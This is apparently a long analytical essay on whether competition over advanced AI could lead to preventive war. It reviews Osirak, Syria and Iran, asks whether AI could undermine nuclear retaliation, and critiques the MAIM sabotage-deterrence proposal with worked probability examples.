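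A state could make its AI projects harder to destroy. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists hardening, concealment and resilience among the ways to discourage an attack, along with threats of retaliation and positive inducements. But protection takes time to build, and a rival may want to strike before it is ready. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, worried that Iran would soon reach a "zone of immunity" by moving uranium enrichment into a mountain at Fordow, where Israeli bombs could not reach it. Dispersing data centres could create the same pressure to strike early for a few years, even if it made an attack pointless afterwards.

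On the fifth premise, Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking a full nuclear response would be as bad for the attacker as letting its rival succeed. They argue that the attacker might still risk a limited attack, using cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, because the victim would also want to avoid nuclear war. Having a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, since the attacker might expect a milder response.

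Extending Patell and Guest's threshold shows how much this gamble depends on the risk of escalation. Say the attacker would lose 100 if dominated and 10 by launching a limited strike, so that it strikes if it thinks domination is more than 10 per cent likely. If the strike also has a one in four chance of starting a nuclear war that adds a loss of 80, its expected loss is 30 and the threshold rises to 30 per cent. If the strike also has only an even chance of stopping the project, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. A leader might still attack if fairly sure of being dominated, but not if merely worried.

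Katzke and Futerman describe three situations in which a state could race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, might not know about the project, or might think they can win. The last seems closest to the present. China's best open-weight models were only months behind the leading closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, and for a country that believes it can catch up, competing is a much better option than bombing the leader. This could change if the gap grew quickly or catching up came to look impossible.

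### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state is known to have attacked another to stop it developing AI. The best available evidence comes from nuclear programmes, most of which were latent capabilities when rivals considered attacking them.

| Target | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | No | The United States considered an attack and decided against it |
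| China, 1969 | Yes, on a small scale | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack but did not carry it out |
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Israel bombed a suspected reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | No | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used new Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

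The attack on Syria fits the fourth premise much better. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. Israel did not publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. The project had depended on North Korean help, and its most important part was in one building.

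Iran's nuclear programme was more like AI, with several sites, a large trained workforce and no finished weapon. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June, and the United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Afterwards, international inspectors could not confirm where it was. Early American estimates of how long the attacks had delayed the programme ranged from a few months to two years. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in conflict again.

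These cases suggest that an attack works best on a small programme that depends on one site and foreign help. Frontier AI development in the United States or China has none of these features. The Osirak raid also produced the kind of project it was meant to prevent, and an attack on AI could do the same by persuading a government to take over commercial development and hide it.

### Restraint between major powers

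Nuclear-armed states have been more cautious with large rivals. The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy enough that in July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping it, possibly by force, but Khrushchev was not interested (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power, and in September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

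China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. American analysts had expected the device to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. If the United States had bombed the sites its analysts considered most important, it might have started a war without stopping the test.

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice five years later. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb but could deliver only a few nuclear weapons. It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders intended to attack or wanted to frighten China into negotiating. The two governments began border talks in October, and the Soviet Union did not attack the facilities.

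Both cases support the view that major powers avoid preventive war, but neither is strong evidence of what would happen over AI. American officials held back in 1964 largely because they expected the shift in power to be small. A government that expected a rival's AI to be decisive would not have that reason for restraint. In 1969, China's few nuclear weapons may have helped deter the Soviet Union, but so might the prospect of a huge land war and an unfriendly American response. The Soviet threat may also have been a bluff, which makes the lack of an attack weak evidence of restraint.

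Looking only at famous crises can also make preventive attack seem more common than it is. Sweden and Brazil both had nuclear programmes that could have led to a bomb, and nobody attacked them. Their neighbours mostly did not expect them to use a bomb for conquest, so the second premise did not hold. Preventive attack therefore appears fairly rare historically, even when a large shift in power is possible.

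### How likely a preventive war over AI is

In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed assessment, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the low estimate for war but applies the comparison to preventive attacks, which need not lead to war.

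The worked example suggests one reason for the finding about monopolies, which may seem odd because the state that is behind has more to fear. Suppose a leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now and expects this to fall to 50 per cent when its rival catches up, with war still costing it 2. War now is worth 6 and peace is worth 6.4 − 2.7*q*, so the leader attacks if *q* exceeds about 0.15. The threshold for the weaker state, which also faced a fall of 30 points, was 0.26. The leader would also accept a war that cost it up to 7, compared with 4 for the weaker state. The leader already expects to get most of what is in dispute, so its rival has little left to offer. A monopoly on AGI might also give the leader cheaper and more effective ways to attack.

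In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the RAND paper's four variables: the nature of the expected power shift, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable. The RAND paper finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country. Slow diffusion reduces the danger because a trailing state may think it has time to catch up, which agrees with the arithmetic for gradual shifts.

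Burdette and Mueller reached a similar conclusion with Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). Preventive war is one of the six, along with new opportunities for aggression, lower costs of fighting, social upheaval, accidents, and bad advice from AI systems. According to RAND's summary of the article, none of these is likely to cause a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further.

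These reasons are good, but they are based on a history in which no state has had, or seemed about to get, a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. A 2 per cent chance of war between the United States and China would also count as "low", but it would still be a very serious danger.

Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of opinion on the risk of attack, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose deterrence through threats of sabotage, at the high end. The two sides differ partly because they are answering different questions. Katzke and Futerman ask what rational states would do if they knew that superintelligence would be decisive, while Burdette and Demelash also consider whether leaders will come to believe this. One can think both that war would be quite likely if rational states had that knowledge and that they are unlikely to have it.

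But leaders' beliefs could change faster than the technology. Mueller argues that even if a disarming first strike with AI is a technical fantasy, the fear that a rival is about to achieve one could lead to preventive action. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state in that position might feel an "imperative to strike first". Mueller also co-wrote the reassuring article about the six paths to war. The two positions are compatible, because a war can be unlikely overall and still become much more likely if leaders believe a rival is close to being able to disarm them.

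Clark therefore concludes that if leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, explaining the technology to them could increase the danger, although keeping them ignorant would seem crazy to most people. The dilemma is less severe if officials also learn how hard it is to field AI and to overcome nuclear forces. Fearon argues in the RAND collection that even a country with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the declining state can keep its independence without starting a war, and the most dangerous form of the second premise is false.

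## Whether AI could undo nuclear retaliation

Fearon's conclusion that no country could safely invade a nuclear-armed rival holds only if some of the rival's weapons would survive an attack and reach the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also think that the threat of retaliation limits what even a large lead in AI could achieve. In a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can still do little to influence Russia on matters Russian leaders would risk nuclear war over. If AI took away Russia's ability to retaliate, that limit would disappear.

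An attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying the whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), cutting the links through which leaders order retaliation, or shooting down whatever the victim launched. Missile silos are the easiest part of an arsenal to locate because they never move. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles had made hardened shelters much less safe, and that better sensors were doing the same to concealment. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities.) AI matters most to their argument about concealment, because submarines and mobile missiles survive by hiding.

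### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and radio waves, so navies mostly search for submarines by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Shipping is adding to the background noise while submarines get quieter. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining a submarine's faint magnetic trace with the sounds that sonar picks up and the slight wake that a radar satellite might see. Suppose a navy divides 10 million square kilometres of ocean into squares of one square kilometre and checks each every hour. A sensor that gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks will produce about 10,000 false alarms an hour. If a second type of sensor has the same false-alarm rate but makes unrelated errors, counting only the squares where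 both report a submarine cuts this to about ten an hour. But if each sensor detects a real submarine 70 per cent of the time, both will detect it only 49 per cent of the time. Better software can ease this trade-off, though a ship, aircraft or drone still has to check the contacts.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed recent case for the attacker. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he proposes adding satellites that send pulses of light into the water. He says they could find even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. That depth looks optimistic, because light that returns from 200 metres has crossed 400 metres of water. In very clear water that removes 2 per cent of the light per metre, only about one part in 3,200 comes back. At 5 per cent per metre, the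 fraction falls to about one part in 800 million.

Pimpale accepts that satellites would detect submarines only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow them. Today's drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. British and Chinese submarines are easier to watch because they have to pass through known narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* estimates that monitoring them would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

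A navy can hide its submarines by jamming the enemy's sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home and use their own sensors to protect them. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. The United States still did not attack, and one obvious reason is that the Soviet Union also had a large force of land-based missiles. Submarine tracking is most dangerous to a country that keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, as Britain does.

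### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China carry many of their land-based missiles on large trucks. Crews hide the trucks under netting, beneath bridges and in tunnels, and can move them at night or under cloud cover. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but the U.S. Air Force could not confirm in its own survey afterwards that the aircraft had destroyed any.

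AI is more promising for finding missile launchers than for finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so foreign developers have plenty of pictures for training a recognition system. Winter-Levy told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI could cut the area an attacker has to search, and perhaps the area it has to strike, by orders of magnitude. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness, and drones could watch a launcher continuously if they survived the other side's air defences.

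The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it moves away. If the launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and the warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres. If the warhead takes only ten minutes, the area falls to about 310 square kilometres, but doubling the launcher's speed raises it to about 1,260. Roads and terrain make the real areas smaller, but the example shows why Winter-Levy lists faster trucks among the useful countermeasures that need no advanced technology. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites, although that would be very provocative.

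Decoys may be more effective still. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's software classifies each correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will label 95 launchers and 45 decoys as real. If the attacker destroys all 140, five launchers survive. To be sure of destroying every launcher, it would have to attack all 1,000 vehicles. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that AI may make this kind of deception more effective. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises Geist's view as AI acting as a "fog of war machine".

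Geist's argument has a gap, since AI can help the attacker recognise decoys as well as help the defender design them. The defender may also never learn which decoys worked. But the attacker has to be right about nearly every vehicle, so the defender only has to leave it unsure about a few.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

A missile defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. Its sensors have to detect the launch, predict the path and guide an interceptor to the warhead. AI could help to distinguish warheads from decoys, but Pimpale expects it mainly to make missile defence cheaper. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as in Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan of the 1980s that proved too expensive. The current American programme, Golden Dome, already includes work on space-based interceptors.

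Pimpale's reasoning relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each additional weapon the other side builds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is hopeless. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence becomes cheap. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. With a tenfold reduction, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile.

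Interceptors in low orbit also spend most of their time out of reach of any given launch site. If only one in twenty is within reach at any moment, neutralising one more missile takes twenty more interceptors. Those twenty would cost $20 million if prices fell tenfold and $2 million if they fell a hundredfold. But a successful first strike would help the attacker a great deal. If only one missile in twenty survived, the victim would have to build twenty more missiles to have one more to fire.

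The victim could also deliver its weapons some other way. Russia has described Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences could not intercept, but it is unclear how close Russia is to deploying it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon suggests that a state facing very good missile defences might smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. This could preserve the threat of retaliation, but it would be dangerous, because the weapons would be outside guarded bases and their discovery in peacetime might start the war they were supposed to deter.

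### Cutting off command and communications

Retaliation also requires radars and satellites to report the attack, someone with authority to decide on a response, and an order that reaches the crews. An attacker could try to disrupt this process instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, out of reach of almost any weapon, but the networks that connect them to the forces are more exposed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on these networks is perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation.

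As in other cyber operations, the attacker would have to build very little. In a commentary published by LawAI, a hypothetical country with AGI uses the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to attack its rivals' cyber defences. Fearon's answer is to disconnect nuclear command systems from all outside networks, a precaution known as an air gap. That would help, but it would not stop every attack. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges even though their control computers had no internet connection. Someone probably carried it in on a memory stick.

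Pimpale is optimistic that AI could solve most of an attacker's problems, but he thinks it is unlikely to give the attacker control of an enemy's warning system. He expects it to be more useful for confusing operators, delaying them or making them doubt what their screens show. A 20-minute delay could keep silo-based missiles from launching before warheads hit them, but it would do little against a submarine that can wait for weeks to fire. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed, so British retaliation does not depend on any network surviving.

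The attacker would also have to hide its software in the enemy's systems, perhaps for years, and rely on it to work in the same few minutes as the missile strike. Repairing or replacing equipment might remove the software without the attacker knowing. If the enemy found the software during a crisis, it could reasonably conclude that an attack was coming.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

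An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one weapon can be much less likely to destroy a whole arsenal. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten targets, and the chances are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten (0.95 to the tenth power). With a 99 per cent chance against each of a hundred targets, it has about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all.

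| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 300 | 99% | 5% | 3 |

Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. If each of the hundred targets is a missile with one warhead, and interceptors stop 80 per cent of those that survive, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 37 to about 82 per cent. But Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one survived, the same defence would let about 40 of them through.

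The assumption that the targets are independent is doubtful, because a single AI system might locate them all. Suppose again that each of ten targets has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but that the only possible cause of failure is one hidden software fault affecting every target. The attacker then has a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything and a 5 per cent chance of destroying nothing. On average, half a weapon still survives, as in the independent case. Correlation makes a perfect strike more likely, but a failure would leave the victim with its whole arsenal. Warning can also make the strike fail against many targets at once, because a country that detects the attack in time may launch all its silo-based missiles.

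An attacker could not be sure how closely its weapons' failures were correlated, because it could test the weapons separately but could never rehearse the whole strike against the real enemy.

### Would the attack become affordable?

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do at the same time for a first strike to succeed: prevent a launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines, find and destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that these have been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make them affordable by doing most of the work of engineers and managers.

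His evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. He thinks AI could do most of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to making and launching the products, including materials, welding and testing.

These figures are not enough to support a tenfold saving. If AI reduced the cost of research and administration to zero, total costs would still be 31 to 51 per cent of what they are now, a two- or threefold saving. AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent to reach a tenfold saving. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect savings there too. A device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand,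 because the price includes design and testing for a small number of units. This makes a large saving plausible, but rocket companies' accounts are weak evidence for the cost of covering an ocean with drones.

The attacker's lead in AI would also have to last. If its satellites and interceptors take ten years to build, a rival whose models are a year behind will have similar design tools for nine of those years. The rival could use these tools to make cheaper missiles and better decoys, so the cost-exchange ratio might barely move. Pimpale's scenario works only if the gap is large enough to keep the rival's costs high throughout construction, or if construction is so fast that the rival has no time to respond.

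Pimpale probably understates how hard the taboo would be to overcome. Lieber and Press found that more accurate missiles could destroy their targets with much smaller warheads, and Pimpale infers that a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. He thinks countries are willing to start wars that deadly. But his estimate counts only deaths in the target country, and it assumes the strike works. A government that saw a 10 per cent chance of losing a few cities would have to expect, on average, hundreds of thousands of deaths among its own people.

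### What the sceptics take for granted

Fearon prefers to begin with what a superintelligence could not do. He objects that if we assume, as many people do, that it could do anything the laws of physics allow, then no defence is possible and there is nothing left to discuss. He says it could not predict a coin toss in a sealed room, so a general who chooses between plans by tossing a coin can keep the choice secret until giving the order. It also could not forecast in detail events that depend on countless unseen interactions, such as whether a war between the United States and China would become nuclear.

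These limits affect prediction more than tracking. Choosing a road at random can hide where a missile truck will go tomorrow, but not where it is once a satellite has found it. Fearon's point about testing is stronger. A first strike would be enormously complicated, with no earlier cases to learn from, so leaders could not tell whether an AI system's forecast of success was accurate.

Even so, an attacker could test many of the parts. A navy that follows a rival's submarines for years can check its tracking whenever one of them returns to port. It could also practise on its own submarines. These tests might make leaders much more confident than Fearon expects, even though they would not prove that all the parts would work together.

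Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a president would have to believe the system and act on it. They imagine an adviser saying that AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and they doubt that any president would stake the country on that claim. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war and doubted that the public would accept one. The United States also lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having much better technology, which suggests that even a military advantage no rival could counter would not automatically bring political control.

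The sceptical case is weakest on time, because its countermeasures assume that the defender notices the danger and has time to respond. Winter-Levy recognises this, and says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Threatened states would have years of warning before a rival could field orbiting interceptors or undersea sensors. They might have no warning of software that extracts more from satellite pictures the rival already has, because outsiders would see no change. So mobile missiles could become vulnerable suddenly, but submarines probably could not.

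How much a country would gain by winning the AI race depends heavily on whether AI could undo nuclear retaliation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a chance above 50 per cent that a country alone in developing superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and lists the loss of rivals' second-strike forces as one way this might happen. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) doubts that winning would allow complete domination. It points out that without a decisive advantage for the winner, the losers could still resist, at least jointly, and might catch up. The first paper also counts faster economic growth as a possible route to domination. If retaliation still works, growth alone is much less likely to be enough, as the American experience with Russia suggests.

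On present evidence, the sceptics have the better argument about a near-perfect strike on Russia or China, but those who think such a strike could succeed are more convincing about smaller arsenals. A country with a dozen mobile launchers and no missile submarines would have good reason to worry about software that could find the launchers.

### How doubt alone can cause trouble

A first strike can be tempting in a crisis even if some enemy weapons would survive it. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if its enemy strikes first, and 60 from the surviving weapons if it strikes first itself. Striking first reduces its expected loss only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 per cent. If AI reduces the expected loss from retaliation to 20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it will worry more about being attacked.

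A government that doubts its deterrent can build more weapons without any help from AI. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, expanding the arsenal from 100 to 300 cuts the chance of destroying them all from 37 to 5 per cent. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. American missile defences and conventional weapons probably did much more than AI to prompt that expansion, but it shows how a state can respond when it fears losing its ability to retaliate.

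Building more weapons takes years. A country can more quickly raise its alert level or adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed. Launch on warning protects missiles in silos but makes retaliation depend on sensors that can be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were incoming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors.

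AI could make warning of a nuclear attack better or worse. Recognizing a launch faster would give leaders more time to think. But there are too few real nuclear attacks to train a system on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. Enemies might also learn to deceive the system, and operators may trust it too much. In experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not reported, and followed its advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

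Small changes in such behaviour add up over time. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years on average, and its officers mistake one in a hundred for a real attack. The chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years is about 5 per cent. If trusting software too much leads them to mistake one in ten, the chance rises to about 39 per cent.

### Confidence, automation and human control

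In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz expects states confident in their ability to retaliate to avoid such risks, since they have little to gain from a faster warning system or an uncrewed bomber that might be less reliable. He notes that senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most important parts of the nuclear system. In 2016 the head of the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile command said he wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects more interest in automation from North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may consider their forces vulnerable.

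Russia fits Horowitz's argument less well. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon and possibly bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation is plausible, but it adds a second cause to a theory that is mainly about confidence in retaliation.

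The Soviet Perimeter system suggests another explanation. Accounts of how it worked differ, and the Soviet Union may never have fully deployed it. In most accounts, Perimeter would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack the United States. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads at the time but feared that a sudden strike on Moscow would leave nobody able to order their use. Horowitz's claim therefore fits this case better if confidence in retaliation includes confidence in the chain of command as well as in the weapons.

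Perimeter was dangerous because an error could have started a nuclear war with few people in a position to stop it. But Perimeter could also have made leaders more patient, since they had less need to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. An AI-based successor might have both effects, and it is hard to predict which would be larger.

Governments also differ in what they mean by deterrence. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, describes a Russian concept of "strategic deterrence" that combines military and non-military pressure and applies in both peace and war. It is more coercive than the usual Western concept, and some scholars stress its preemptive element. Zatsepina worries that decision aids built on such different assumptions would misinterpret the other side's actions. For example, software designed around Russian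 doctrine might classify a precautionary dispersal of American bombers as preparation for an attack. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about which AI systems Russia uses.

In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, an essay from about 2019, the Chinese scholar Cai says the nuclear balance has been under threat, particularly since 2002, when the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. She thinks stability now also depends on economic ties and on many more states than the two Cold War superpowers. In her view, AI could let a weaker country inflict disproportionate harm on a stronger one that relies more on computer networks. A Chinese reader of her essay may not agree with American officials who consider AI-assisted missile defence purely protective.

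In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees this as evidence of a growing international consensus. Horowitz lists China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons.

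China's position does not fit well with a simple version of Horowitz's theory, since its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's and it might be expected to want more automation. But a public promise is weak evidence of what a country builds in secret. The promise also does not prevent either country from using AI to detect missile launches, track the other's submarines or recommend targets, so a person could still make the final decision based on a false warning from a machine.

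## Whether threats of sabotage could keep the peace

A government that fears a rival's future AI could threaten an attack to try to make the rival stop developing it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that major powers would deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. They called this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the mutual vulnerability of the Cold War.

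*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence will fear for its survival, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it. The state can detect the project, since it needs enormous data centres and AI companies guard their secrets badly, and can also disable it. Because every major power knows this, the paper concludes, none of them tries to build superintelligence alone.

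*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. A state would start with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a model's training. It could then move up to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the least severe attacks gives the rival a chance to back down.

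MAIM applies deterrence to the latency period. A state has to carry out the threat before the capability exists, since a rival with a working superintelligence might be able to block the attack. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack, and it depends just as heavily on leaders' forecasts. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

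### How it differs from nuclear retaliation

In a nuclear standoff, a nuclear attack triggers retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious trigger, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three, which include a response that would succeed.

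| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | Research progress, with no agreed danger point |
| When it happens | After the attack | Before the capability exists |
| What a state must detect | Missiles or explosions | What a rival's researchers and computers are doing |
| How well it works | Devastating if enough weapons survive | Uncertain, because the victim can repair, rebuild or move |

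Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that it does not rely on retaliation, so a government does not need a force that survives a first strike. The victim also does not need to know who attacked, because a government deciding whether to start a project has to allow for sabotage by anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can delay a project. But it is a poor way to tell a rival what to stop doing, since the rival may blame a data centre fire on bad wiring.

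A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what a race to artificial general intelligence lacks. In its nuclear case, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it does not, and *I* is the cost of the attempt. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize must exceed about 120 if the strike is 90 per cent likely to work, and 9,100 if it is only 10 per cent likely. Retaliation makes waiting safe for both sides. In the model's AI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot retaliate and waiting protects nobody.

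MAIM is meant to restore a penalty by using sabotage to impose it before anyone wins. How much this penalty is needed depends on the model's assumption that the winner would completely dominate its rivals. That assumption is doubtful for rivals whose nuclear forces would survive.

Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to do so.

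### Delaney's version of the argument

Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote the article with the seven features, later set out the argument more carefully. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur for simplicity. He reduces MAIM to three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
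2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development.
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

The argument could support a prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. It could also support a recommendation that the two countries advance slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other, because this is the safest path they are likely to take.

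Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent, and each of the other two about 60 per cent if the claims before it hold. Together, these give the prediction a probability of about 25 per cent. However, he counts the second claim as true only if attacks delay American development by at least six months, so the 25 per cent is closer to the chance that sabotage happens and works than to the chance that threats keep the peace. If a threat stopped the United States from ever starting to race, there would be no attacks, and the second claim would count as false. Two countries could also exchange several rounds of sabotage, with people killed, before reaching the settlement he describes.

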